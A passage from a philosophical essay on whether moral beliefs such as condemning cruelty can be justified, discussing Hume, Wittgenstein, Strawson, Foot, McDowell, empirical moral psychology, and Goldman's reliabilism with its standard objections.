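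If human nature sets a standard, the woman who condemns the tormentor can cite it as a reason. The view that some commitments need no justification only means that she doesn't have to give a reason, provided her belief that he is doing wrong is one of those commitments.

### Hume on beliefs that nature does not let us drop

Everyone believes that the furniture is still there when nobody is looking at it. In the *Treatise*, Hume could find no good argument for this belief. He concluded that we may ask what causes people to believe in physical objects, but that it is "in vain to ask" whether there are any, because all our reasoning takes them for granted. He thought the same about expecting the future to resemble the past. Someone who has often felt the heat of a flame expects the next one to be hot from habit rather than from an argument, since any argument would have to assume that the past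 is a guide to the future.

Hume says that nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe. He describes sceptical arguments driving him to despair until he had dinner and played backgammon with his friends. When he returned to the arguments, they seemed so cold and strained that he had no heart to go on with them.

This is mainly an account of causes. Hume explains why nobody stays a sceptic for long, but he doesn't claim that backgammon refutes scepticism. But he also ranks the causes. He accepts principles of the imagination that are "permanent, irresistible, and universal", such as the habit of inferring effects from causes, because human life would collapse without them. He rejects weak and changeable principles because human life gets on well without them.

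The belief that it is wrong to hurt a stranger for fun does poorly on this test. Roman crowds went to the arena to watch strangers die, then went home to their families. People can evidently lose this belief, or never acquire it, and still live ordinary lives. If any moral commitment is irresistible in Hume's sense, it is probably something more general.

### Wittgenstein's forms of life

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. When he gets past 1000 he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way as before. His teacher can repeat the examples and explanations, but the pupil may interpret these in his own way too. When the teacher has no more reasons to give, Wittgenstein says, he has reached bedrock and is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

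Later in the book, Wittgenstein writes that forms of life are the given, which has to be accepted. He never defines "forms of life", but the phrase seems to cover the shared activities and reactions that give people's words a use, such as counting, measuring, making promises and comforting someone who is hurt. Shortly before this, he observes that mathematicians do not generally quarrel over the result of a calculation. If they did, calculating would not exist, and there would be no correct result to justify.

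People give and assess evidence within what Wittgenstein calls forms of life. Forms of life don't themselves serve as evidence, so they are not given in the sense that Sellars attacked. In *On Certainty*, his late notes, Wittgenstein describes some things as beyond being justified or unjustified. *Are Our Moral Responsibility Practices Justified?* (De Mesel 2018) collects his descriptions of these things, including that they belong to "the scaffolding of our thoughts". On this view, calling such a thing unjustified is the same mistake as calling it justified.

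It is hard to say which moral beliefs, if any, belong to the scaffolding. People disagree about the treatment of animals and prisoners far more than mathematicians disagree about sums, and they give reasons on both sides. The phrase "has to be accepted" is plausibly a remark about where explanations end, which could be somewhere else for the Space Cannibals. It cannot mean that everyone must approve of whatever a form of life contains, because slave-owning societies had forms of life too.

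### Strawson on resentment and gratitude

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson applies this kind of thinking to morality in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). He discusses determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes settle everything that happens, including what people do. Those he calls pessimists think that if determinism is true, nobody really deserves blame. Those he calls optimists reply that blame would still be justified because it improves people's behaviour. Strawson thinks both sides are looking for the wrong sort of support for blame.

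Strawson points out that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it in the full sense only in the second case. People care a great deal about whether others bear them goodwill. Strawson calls the feelings that express this concern reactive attitudes, and they include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. Some of them concern the treatment of other people. The woman who sees the tormentor at work feels indignation, which Strawson describes as resentment on behalf of another. He says that being prone to such feelings is the same thing as demanding goodwill.

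We withdraw resentment in two kinds of cases. Someone who was pushed, or who didn't know what he was doing, has an excuse, because he showed no ill will. A small child or someone who is deluded is exempt, because he is not yet, or not now, capable of ordinary adult relationships. We take what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward him, and think about how to treat, train or manage him. We can still fight with someone we see this way, but we can't quarrel with him.

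Strawson makes three claims about this framework of attitudes, and each needs a different argument. McKenna and Russell separate several of his arguments in a similar way in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*.

He claims that we cannot give the framework up. He finds it "practically inconceivable" that a philosophical theory could stop people from resenting injuries and being grateful for kindness. We can take the objective attitude toward a normal adult for a while, out of curiosity or for relief from the strain of dealing with him, but we cannot take it toward everyone all the time.

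He also claims that determinism gives us no reason to give up the framework. It does not imply that everyone has an excuse, since that would require universal goodwill, or that everyone is exempt, since not everyone can be abnormal. If we could choose whether to keep the framework, the rational way to decide would be to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant.

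Finally, he claims that the demand for a justification is confused. We can ask whether a particular person's resentment is justified, and answer by citing excuses and exemptions. But the whole framework comes with human society, and it "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". In a footnote he compares it to induction, which people neither choose nor could give up, as Hume had shown.

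### A gap that Strawson admitted

One of the arguments about determinism fails, and Strawson later said so. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, recounts his exchange with the philosopher Rajendra Prasad, who in 1995 set out the argument as follows:

- If someone has an excuse or is exempt, it is inappropriate to resent him.
- Determinism does not imply that everyone has an excuse or is exempt.
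- So determinism does not imply that resentment is inappropriate.

The conclusion does not follow because, as Prasad pointed out, determinism might make resentment inappropriate directly, without excusing or exempting anyone. Strawson could make the argument valid by adding that only excuses and exemptions make resentment inappropriate. But then he would be assuming that determinism does not make it inappropriate, which is what he set out to prove.

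Strawson replied that Prasad had shown conclusively that the argument was "either invalid or question-begging". He now argued directly that determinism leaves people free enough to be responsible. A man could have acted otherwise if nothing compelled him, he had the means and the opportunity, and he knew what he was doing and what else he might do. None of these conditions requires his choice to be uncaused. This position is respectable but much more traditional than the one Strawson is famous for, and it answers the pessimist's question instead of dismissing it.

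His argument about gains and losses has a different limitation. A life without gratitude or adult love would no doubt be bleak, which is a reason to want to keep the framework but not a reason to think that the people we blame deserve blame. Someone might be happier believing that her dead husband can hear her, but this would not make the belief any more likely to be true. In *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, McGeer reads Strawson as defending reactive attitudes partly because of how they regulate behaviour. On that reading the framework is justified, but only by the value of its effects, and a sceptic can ask what justifies valuing those effects.

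### Whether being unable to stop is a justification

The philosopher Paul Russell objects to Strawson's claim that we cannot give the framework up. In *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, he distinguishes a general liability to resentment from particular instances of it. Humans may well be liable to resentment by nature, and this liability may need no justification, but it doesn't follow that any instance of resentment is justified. Similarly, people are naturally prone to fear, but on a perfectly safe island all their fears would be mistaken.

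He asks readers to imagine discovering that everyone is under hidden control or social manipulation. People would still be liable to resent one another, but a sceptic could reasonably say that none of their resentment was justified. Paul Russell thinks we could probably stop feeling resentment that we judged to be unjustified. If we couldn't, he says, that might be disturbing, but it would not make the resentment appropriate. Gary Watson makes much the same point when he asks "So what if it's true?" about Strawson's psychological claim, a remark Heyndels quotes in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*.

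Strawson answers a slightly different challenge. He says it is useless to ask whether it would be rational to do something our nature makes us unable to do. If nobody can give up resentment, then nobody has a duty to, but our inability to stop resenting the tormentor does not make him deserve resentment. In the same way, the bystander had no duty to save both swimmers, but her weakness did not make it good that one of them drowned.

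We also don't know how much we would lose by giving up resentment. According to Paul Russell, several critics doubt that love and friendship depend on it. If these critics are right, people could give it up without taking the cold, managerial view of everyone that Strawson describes.

The best reply is that Strawson never meant to infer that blame is justified from our inability to stop blaming people. De Mesel argues for this against D. Justin Coates, who thinks Strawson justifies blame by showing that it is necessary for ordinary relationships, which are themselves justified. De Mesel points out that if those relationships can be neither justified nor unjustified, as *On Certainty* suggests, then the same is true of the practices they require. Someone who is asked "Why do you resent her?" can answer with a justification. The question "Why do we resent people?" may be a request for a causal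 explanation, but De Mesel thinks it is a mistake to treat it as a request for a justification.

Paul Russell's objection was about instances, though, and this reply seems to address only the practice. A pessimist could agree that the practice needs no justification and still say that every case of resentment is unjustified. Hieronymi (2024) offers an answer in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*. On this interpretation, we exempt people who are incapable of statistically ordinary relationships, so what we expect of people depends on what most of them can do.

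Hieronymi imagines a society whose members all naturally have only the memory, attention and self-control that people now have when fairly drunk. They would expect less of one another rather than spend their lives excusing one another, and an outburst that we find insulting would be unremarkable to them. Therefore, no condition that everyone shares could exempt everyone, because people's expectations would adjust to it. If determinism is true, it is true of everyone, so it cannot count against resentment by the standards that people actually use.

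This is a good answer to the worry about determinism. It is less convincing about the population under hidden control, whose condition is also universal. Most people would want to know about the control before they went on blaming one another, and it would be strange to tell them that it made no difference because everybody was controlled. Heyndels accepts this reading of Strawson but doubts that it will persuade Strawson's opponents. Heyndels thinks a defender would need many more examples of cases in which asking for a justification makes no sense. Hill (2024), in *Strawsonian Hard Determinism*, even argues that Strawson's deepest commitments support a form of hard determinism that leaves our practices largely as they are. Hard determinism is the view that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility.

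If the reply succeeds, it protects the fact that people make demands on one another and resent having them ignored, but not any particular demand. Hieronymi says that different societies may demand different things, and recognises that this invites a charge of relativism. If standards follow what is ordinary, cruelty would seem to stop being disrespectful once enough people practised it. Hieronymi answers that people can criticise a whole society's standards by appealing to ideals, such as equality or sparing sentient creatures pain. They don't have to prove an ideal correct before using it this way, and the best defence of one is to display it vividly, perhaps in a work of art.

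So the belief that it is wrong to hurt a stranger for fun is supported by an ideal that does not come with human society. Strawson hints at this when he says that we demand goodwill toward all those on whose behalf we can feel indignation, "i.e. as we now think, towards all men". People have not always thought so. Members of a society could feel resentment, gratitude and guilt without feeling any indignation about what happens to outsiders. The Cannibals, who take their oaths so seriously, may well resent a broken promise as bitterly as any human. Emilsson (2024) draws a similar line in *Minimal Optimism*, arguing that people are inescapably committed to the concept of responsibility but not to any particular conception of it.

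### Wolves that hunt in packs

The other claim about human nature is more ambitious, because it is meant to give a reason for condemning cruelty. It starts from statements about how a kind of living thing lives, such as "Wolves hunt in packs", which the American philosopher Michael Thompson examined in "The Representation of Life" (1995). A wolf that hunts alone doesn't make this statement false, and the statement doesn't mean that most wolves hunt in packs. Likewise, "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true, although most mayflies die long before they can breed.

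Such a statement makes it possible to judge an individual:

1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. This wolf does not hunt with the pack.
3. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the British philosopher Philippa Foot used this pattern to explain moral goodness. She added that the feature must play a part in the life of the species. A blue tit without the usual blue patch on its head need not be defective, because the patch may do nothing for the bird. But an owl that cannot see in the dark is defective, and so is a wolf that eats the kill without joining the hunt.

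Foot argued that we evaluate human beings in the same way. People cannot live well without cooperation, which often depends on getting others to do things they can't be forced to do. Promises make this possible, so a person who breaks a promise whenever it suits him has something wrong with him, as the idle wolf does. Cruelty would be a defect for similar reasons. Foot thought human good includes more than survival and reproduction, and she allowed that someone who chooses not to have children may be living well.

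Foot's theory gives grounds for condemning some people whom desire-based theories give no grounds to condemn. She can say that Street's coherent Caligula is a defective human being, whatever he values. She would have more trouble with the Cannibals, since they are not human. If killing for fun is part of how their species lives, and is useful to it, then a Cannibal who enjoys killing appears to be a sound member of its species.

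Foot also has to answer Hume's Law. If "defective" means only that the wolf lacks something that plays a part in the life of wolves, the conclusion follows, but it is natural history and leaves open whether anyone should do anything about the defect. If "defective" means that the wolf ought to be different, or has a reason to be, then either the statement about wolves was already normative or the argument needs a bridge premise. Thompson and Foot might accept that statements about life forms are evaluative from the start, but then the argument does not derive values from anything value-free.

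### McDowell's reasoning wolf

John McDowell raised the difficulty with a story in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), written for a volume in Foot's honour. A wolf that has always simply joined the hunt acquires reason, and can now step back from the impulse and wonder why it should. Someone might tell it that wolves need to hunt in packs. The wolf can agree and then notice that it might still get its share of the meat if it dozed while the others hunted.

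The wolf's reasoning contains no mistake about wolves. A person cannot infer how many teeth he has from "Human beings have thirty-two teeth", and the wolf cannot infer what it needs from what wolves need. The wolf might also accept that staying behind would make it a poor specimen, and not care. Once it can reason, its nature no longer determines what it does and becomes one more fact for it to consider.

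McDowell thinks reasons for being honest or kind don't need support from biology, so he doesn't conclude that the wolf should stay behind. In his view, a good upbringing gives people a "second nature" that lets them see these reasons. Like his defence of external reasons, this doesn't help someone who suspects that his upbringing taught him to see reasons that aren't there.

Foot answers by questioning what the wolf means by a reason. Following Warren Quinn, she rejects the idea that being rational is just being good at getting what one wants. If it were, a man could be perfectly rational in doing something vile, and it would be hard to see why being rational was so important. She holds that reasoning well, for a human being, includes treating a promise or another person's need as a reason. A man who understands all this and asks why he should keep his promise is asking for a reason to do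 what he already has reason to do.

The answer works against someone who assumes that only self-interest gives reasons, because his assumption is no better justified than Foot's. But the wolf could also ask why good reasoning, for a wolf, includes concern for the pack. If Foot replies that wolves live by cooperating, she has returned to the fact the wolf already accepted.

### Violence and partisanship are natural too

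When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills his predecessor's cubs, which makes the lionesses ready to mate again sooner. "Male lions kill their predecessors' cubs" looks like the sort of statement Thompson had in mind, and the behaviour clearly plays a part in reproduction. By Foot's pattern, a lion that spares the cubs is defective. That conclusion may be acceptable for lions, but humans have violent relatives too. In a 2014 study of records from 18 chimpanzee communities, Wilson and colleagues counted 152 killings that researchers had observed, inferred or suspected. They found that the killers' reproductive interests explained the pattern better than human disturbance did.

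Humans also favour their own group, even when the groups are trivial. In about 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues asked 48 schoolboys in Bristol whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers told each boy which painter's group he was in, but had assigned the groups at random. The boys then divided money between other boys, whom they knew only by number and group. They tended to give more to their own group, and often accepted a smaller sum for it to increase its lead over the other.

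Foot has a partial defence, because a statement about a life form is not a statistic. Even if humans have often killed outsiders, "Humans kill outsiders" need not belong in a description of how humans live, just as the early deaths of most mayflies don't belong in a description of how mayflies live. But then we need a way to decide what does belong. Raiding neighbours may sometimes have helped people to survive and have children, so a test based on survival and reproduction could include it. If we instead ask whether a trait belongs to a *good* human life, we are using our values to select the parts of human nature that count.

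Rosalind Hursthouse, who developed Foot's approach in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), accepts that people assess human nature from within an ethical outlook they already have. This means that facts about human nature can help someone correct her values, for example by showing that nobody could live by them, but cannot supply her with values if she has none.

### What infants and societies have in common

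Much of the argument so far depends on philosophers' assumptions about what people are like. Hieronymi, for example, admits to doing "armchair social science". Psychologists and anthropologists have tried to find out how much of morality people actually share.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported the best-known infant studies in 2007. They showed babies a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. An experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer to see which the baby would reach for. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper, and so did all 12 of the six-month-olds. The babies showed no such preference when the characters pushed an object that had no eyes and did not move by itself.

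These samples were small, and later results were mixed. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together, attempted a much larger replication, published by Lucca and colleagues in 2025. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. About 49 per cent chose the helper, as would be expected if they were choosing at random. In the comparison condition, with a lifeless object, about 56 per cent chose the character that pushed the object up. The infants watched the events on a screen instead of a live puppet show, which might explain some of the difference in results. But the original finding is now much weaker evidence that infants of this age prefer helpers.

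A successful replication would have suggested that people begin to prefer helpers before anyone can teach them morality in words. That is a claim about what causes the preference, and it has little to do with whether the preference is justified. A baby who reaches for a toy has not judged that hindering is wrong. In 2013, Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants of nine and fourteen months preferred a puppet that mistreated another puppet whose taste in food differed from the infants' own. If an early origin justified kindness, it would justify this preference as well. At most, such studies could help show that a tendency is one of Hume's permanent and universal principles.

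The evidence from different societies is better. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in "Is It Good to Cooperate?", searched ethnographic records of 60 societies, which came from a standard sample designed to represent different cultural areas. They looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
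- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

The records contained 962 judgements of these behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired someone who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid. Not every behaviour appeared in every society's records. In 2024, Alfano, Cheong and Curry used a computer to count morally relevant words in the records of 196 more societies, and again found most of the seven values in most of them. Outsiders chose what to write down in these records, and word counts are a rough measure of what people value. Still, such near-unanimity would be surprising if societies could approve of just anything.

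This supports Foot's claim that human beings live by cooperating, and Strawson's claim that any society makes some demands on its members. Whether it also supports the values themselves depends on why the societies agree. When many witnesses independently give the same account of an accident, the best explanation is usually that it happened that way. But Curry and his colleagues theorize that moral rules solve problems of cooperation that people meet wherever they live together, which would explain the agreement whether or not the rules are true. An evolutionary account of why people care about such rules might even be a reason to doubt the rules.

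Someone who already thinks it good for people to live together in peace can learn from these studies which rules to value. But the woman needs a rule about strangers, and most of the seven behaviours concern people who already have ties to one another. A warrior could look after his relatives, fight bravely for his group, obey his chief, repay his debts, share the plunder fairly and never steal, yet still torment a captive for fun.

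## Justification as a kind of causal history

Critics of each starting point have complained that it explains why people hold a value without showing that they are right to hold it. The complaint assumes that explaining a belief is one job and justifying it is another. Some philosophers doubt this, but it is easy to run together three different views about causes and justification:

- Philosophers should study what causes beliefs and stop asking which beliefs are justified.
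- A belief is justified if it has the right kind of causal history.
- A belief is justified only if good grounds cause it, but something other than causes makes the grounds good.

If justification is the right kind of causal history, the woman who says her parents brought her up to condemn cruelty may be giving a justification after all.

### Settling for psychology

Philosophers had long hoped to derive science from sense experience, or at least to translate claims about physical objects into claims about experience. In 1969 the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that both hopes had failed and that epistemology should continue as a branch of psychology. It would study how people get from a little light on the retina to a whole theory of the world, which he described as the relation between "the meager input and the torrential output" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's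 *Naturalized Epistemology*). Quine saw no harm in using science to study science, because he no longer expected epistemology to prove that science was right.

Jaegwon Kim objected that this changes the subject. In *What is "naturalized epistemology?"* (1988), he writes that epistemologists since Descartes have asked what conditions a belief must meet for us to be justified in accepting it, and which beliefs meet them. A psychologist could trace every step from a person's retina to her belief that the cat is on the mat without answering either question. As *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized* explains the objection, Descartes wanted to know which of his inherited beliefs he should keep. He could not learn this from what Kim calls "a purely descriptive, causal-nomological science of human cognition", or a science of the laws by which people come to believe things.

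Kim adds that without a normative concept of justification we lose the concept of knowledge too. He also argues that we cannot say what a person believes without a normative idea of rationality. For example, if a man says it is raining but hangs out his washing and expects it to dry, we hesitate to say that he believes it is raining. This argument is less secure, because perhaps we only have to expect people's beliefs and actions to fit together, as we expect a hungry dog to come to its bowl, without thinking that they *ought* to.

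Kim's main objection also applies to values. A psychologist might explain how scolding and sympathy turn a human child into an adult horrified by cruelty, and how a Cannibal childhood produces delight in killing. Someone wondering whether to go on condemning cruelty would learn from these explanations where his attitude came from, but would still have to decide whether to keep it.

Quine may never have meant to abandon the study of justification. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* points out that he worked on normative questions in epistemology both early and late in his career. Hookway's *Naturalism and Rationality* says that Quine and other naturalists, such as Larry Laudan, answer the objection by treating norms for belief as instrumental, like advice on how to reach the goals of inquiry. Psychology can support such advice, for instance by showing that people generalise too quickly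 from a few vivid cases. But the advice is still about how people should form beliefs, so causal study has not replaced the study of justification.

### Goldman's reliable processes

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman kept the old question of what makes a belief justified and gave it a causal answer. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman 1979) begins with theories that ignore why a person holds a belief. Under one of them, a belief is justified if its holder cannot doubt it. Goldman replies that during the Watergate scandal some people may have been so dazzled by the presidency that no evidence could make them doubt Nixon's honesty, and that this would not have justified their trust in him.

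Another theory counts a belief as justified if nobody could hold it falsely. Goldman imagines Humperdink, who takes logic lessons from Elmer Fraud. Fraud tells him that any "either-or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes across a statement with forty parts, the seventh of which is "I exist", and believes it because of Fraud's rule. Anyone who believes the statement must exist, which makes it true, so nobody could believe it falsely, but Humperdink hasn't noticed that. His belief is unjustified because it comes from a foolish rule.

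Goldman then asks what the bad causes of belief have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation all produce a lot of false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's definition has a clause for processes that start from other beliefs, as reasoning does:

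- If a belief results directly from a reliable process that does not take other beliefs as input, it is justified.
- If a belief results directly from a process that does take other beliefs as input, it is justified if those beliefs are justified and the process is at least conditionally reliable.
- No other beliefs are justified.

A process is conditionally reliable if enough of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. Addition is conditionally reliable, even though adding up false figures gives a false total. An accountant who has no justification for believing the figures has none for believing the total, however carefully she adds.

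This allows the regress of reasons to stop. The woman believes that the stranger is injured because she believes he is bleeding, which she believes because she sees it. The regress stops there because her eyesight is not another belief that needs support. It also differs from a bare assumption, since someone who "assumes the opposite" of what good eyesight shows him will usually be wrong. She does not need to know that her eyes are reliable to be justified. Goldman allows that people can be justified without being able to say why, as when someone learned a fact from excellent evidence but has since forgotten the evidence.

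Her upbringing might therefore justify her moral belief, if her parents' way of teaching tends to produce true moral beliefs. This condition concerns more than where the belief came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reliabilism describes how David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Someone could know how heat makes the mercury rise and still not know whether the thermometer's scale is right. To find out, he would have to compare its readings with the actual temperature.

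Goldman also does not claim to have deduced a norm from facts. He calls "justified" a term of appraisal and says that any synonym for it would be evaluative too. He compares his task to a utilitarian's, who says that an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. The condition contains no moral words, but the claim that it makes acts right is a moral claim. Similarly, Goldman's principle that reliable processes justify beliefs is a bridge premise about what people may reasonably believe.

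### A glimpse of a goat

Goldman illustrates degrees of justification with a man who thinks he has just seen a mountain goat. The man is better justified if he had a good look from thirty yards than if he caught a brief glimpse from far away because, Goldman says, beliefs based on such glimpses are wrong more often.

Suppose a hiker forms 1,000 beliefs in one summer about what animals he can see. He has a good look in 800 cases and is right in 784 of them. The other 200 are distant glimpses, and he is right in 100. In 20 of these glimpses he thinks the animal is a goat, and he is right in 18, because few other animals there are large and white. His latest belief is that he has seen a goat. He formed it from a distant glimpse, and it is true. How reliable was the process that produced it?

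| Description of the process | True beliefs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing an animal | 884 of 1,000 | 88.4% |
| Glimpsing an animal from far away | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Taking a distant animal for a goat | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| This one glimpse, at this time and place | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Every description of the process is correct, and the definition does not specify which one counts. If we always chose the narrowest, every true belief would come from a perfectly reliable process and every false belief from a perfectly unreliable one, so "justified" would mean no more than "true".

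Goldman saw the difficulty and replied that people ordinarily describe processes broadly. He suggested that a process should count only if it accepts inputs with any content. This would exclude "believing whatever the Pope asserts", which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. It might also exclude the row about goats. But the hiker's belief would still come from a process that is right either 88 or 50 per cent of the time, depending on how the process is described, and he could not be both justified and unjustified in holding it. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts this "generality problem" among the three most important for Goldman's theory.

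Feldman and Conee (1985) avoid the problem by making justification depend only on a person's evidence and not on the process that led to the belief. The hiker's evidence is a small white shape on a hillside, and we can ask how well it supports "That is a goat" without classifying what went on in his head. But to know whether he holds the belief *because of* that evidence, we also have to describe how he got from the evidence to the belief, and there may again be several ways to do that.

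### Norman and the demon's victim

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or impossible, or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the president is in New York. He has no evidence about where the president is, but his clairvoyance produced the belief and it is true. According to reliabilism, his belief is justified. But to most readers he seems no more justified than someone who believes a hunch.

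Goldman had already modified his theory because of a similar case. Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that year are nearly all mistaken. He has strong reason to trust them, but he goes on believing his memories, which are genuine. Goldman says Jones is not justified, because he could and should have used the evidence he had. Under the revised theory, a belief is justified only if the person also had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up.

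The addition works for Jones because he has evidence against his memories, but Norman seems to have no evidence against his clairvoyance. Goldman argued in 1986 that Norman does, because he ought to reason that if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed signs of it before. This is plausible if Norman is an adult whose visions have gone unchecked for years, but less so if this is his first vision. A reliabilist could insist that Norman is justified, just as a small child is justified in believing that her mother is in the room even though she has no evidence that her eyes are reliable. Critics would then have to explain why clairvoyance needs such evidence and eyesight doesn't.

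In *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, Simion discusses Hilary Kornblith's case of a young physicist who expects praise for his paper. A senior colleague raises a devastating objection, but the physicist can't bear criticism and pays so little attention that he doesn't hear it. Goldman's condition about available processes does not obviously apply, because Goldman explains it in terms of using evidence a person already has. He thinks it would be too demanding to require people to gather all the evidence they could. The physicist's belief seems unjustified because of something he failed to do, which is an odd thing to include in a causal history. A bigot who never listens to the people he despises may be in the same position.

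Reliabilism also seems to deny justification to some people who have it. In the early 1980s, Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer asked readers to imagine someone whose experiences are exactly like their own but all come from a deceiving demon. Nearly everything he believes about his surroundings is false, so his perception is unreliable. But he reasons as carefully as anyone, and it is hard to see how he could do better. Most people are inclined to say his beliefs are as justified as their own.

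In 1979, Goldman replied to the opposite case, in which a kind demon makes wishes come true and so makes wishful thinking reliable. He suggested that reliability might mean reliability in an environment that nobody is manipulating, or in the actual world. Either meaning would allow the deceived man to be justified, since perception is reliable where there are no demons and presumably reliable in the actual world. But Goldman noted that the actual world might contain a demon who has not yet begun to grant wishes. Wishful thinking would then be reliable in the long run, even by the standard of the actual world.

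He finally says that he wants to explain why people *count* certain beliefs as justified. They do so because they believe that certain processes are reliable, whether or not those processes are. This explains why people reject wishful thinking and clairvoyance but sympathise with the demon's victim. However, it explains only what causes people to call a belief justified, not whether they are right to do so. If the Cannibals think that joy in killing reliably reveals what is good, the same account explains why they call their values justified.

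### Reasons that are also causes

Someone could reject reliabilism and still think that a belief is justified only if its grounds cause it. Goldman accepts this requirement and is not persuaded by Lehrer's case against it, in which a lawyer has a good argument that his client is innocent but believes it solely because of some cards. The more clearly Goldman imagines that the cards alone produce the belief, the less he is inclined to call it knowledge.

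Many followers of Wittgenstein in the 1950s drew a stronger contrast between reasons and causes. They held that giving someone's reason for acting makes sense of the act without stating a cause. Donald Davidson answered them in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). His central argument is that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason.

Suppose a passer-by drags the tormentor away from the stranger. He knows that the stranger is in pain, but he has also been wanting to hit the tormentor, who owes him money. Both facts make sense of what he did. If he acted only because of the stranger's pain, something must distinguish that reason from the one he had but didn't act on. Davidson says the difference is that only the reason involving the stranger's pain caused him to act.

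Davidson's opponents argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that a passer-by's desire to help a stranger is connected in meaning to helping him. Davidson replied that this connection depends on how we describe the events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" could hardly be false, but it still describes one event causing another. Likewise, the passer-by's desire can be both his reason for helping and a cause of his action.

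Davidson later showed that a desire and a belief can cause an action without being the reason for it. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go *for* that reason, or even on purpose. To be the reason for an act, a desire and a belief must cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is.

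The same is true of beliefs. A juror might be so shocked by the fingerprint evidence that she faints, hits her head and wakes up convinced that the defendant is guilty. The evidence caused her belief, but her belief isn't based on it. If "the right way" just means the way a reasonable person would respond, then even the distinction between having a reason and acting on it is partly normative.

### Whether moral judgement is reliable

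If reliabilism is correct, the woman's belief that the tormentor is doing wrong is justified as long as it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs and no available evidence should make her give it up. She does not have to convince the Cannibals. On Huemer's view, both she and a Cannibal could be justified, since each goes by how things seem. Reliabilism is stricter, because if humans and Cannibals disagree about enough moral questions, their ways of forming moral beliefs cannot both be reliable.

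This gives an answer to Sextus, who thought that two people with opposite assumptions deserve equal credence. One may have a reliable source while the other does not. But neither of them can tell from this which one he is. We can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, whose temperature we know. To check a moral faculty the same way, we would need to know already that some acts were right or wrong.

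If a hundred humans and a hundred Cannibals all believe what their elders taught them about killing for fun, the process of believing what one's elders teach gives the right answer exactly half the time, whichever side is right. We can calculate that without making any moral judgement. The process of believing what *human* elders teach gives the right answer either every time or never, and we have to know whether killing for fun is wrong to say which.

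The generality problem is therefore worse for moral beliefs than for beliefs about goats. The woman will say that she had a humane upbringing, and that humane upbringings produce true moral beliefs. A Cannibal will say that he had a spirited upbringing, and that spirited upbringings produce them. Each chooses a description that only someone with certain values would think relevant.

The concept of truth is a further obstacle to getting values from facts in this way. Goldman lists "is true" among the non-epistemic terms, and for beliefs about animals it brings in nothing normative. But to say that it is *true* that cruelty is wrong is to say that cruelty is wrong. So an account of how reliable someone's moral judgement is will itself contain moral claims, unless moral truths are just descriptive truths. If Mackie is right that all moral judgements are in error, the human process and the Cannibal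 one are both unreliable, and nobody's moral beliefs are justified.

The part of moral thinking that takes beliefs as input is easier to test. A logician can confirm that a valid argument with a moral premise has a true conclusion if its premises are true. But by Goldman's definition, the conclusion is justified only if the moral premise is. Justifying that premise with other moral beliefs raises the question of whether a set of beliefs can support itself.

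### The charge of self-defeat

A reductionist who holds that justification is *nothing but* causal history presumably thinks his own view is justified. If that means only that certain causes led him to hold it, his opponents can say the same about theirs, and he seems to have given up any claim that people should agree with him.

The objection works well against someone who gives reasons for thinking that no belief is justified. It is less effective against a reliabilist, who does not deny that beliefs are justified. Explaining justification as a kind of causal history does not make it useless, just as discovering that water is H2O did not make water useless. The reliabilist can still say that his arguments deserve attention because they come from a kind of reasoning that tends to lead to the truth, which is not equally so of every argument.

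Sellars had a more specific complaint. In a passage McDowell quotes, he says that trying to analyse epistemic facts into non-epistemic ones is "a mistake of a piece with the so-called 'naturalistic fallacy' in ethics". Norman's case can illustrate this, since we can know that Norman's clairvoyance is reliable and still ask whether he is justified. But as with "good", the open question shows at most that reliability and justification are different concepts.

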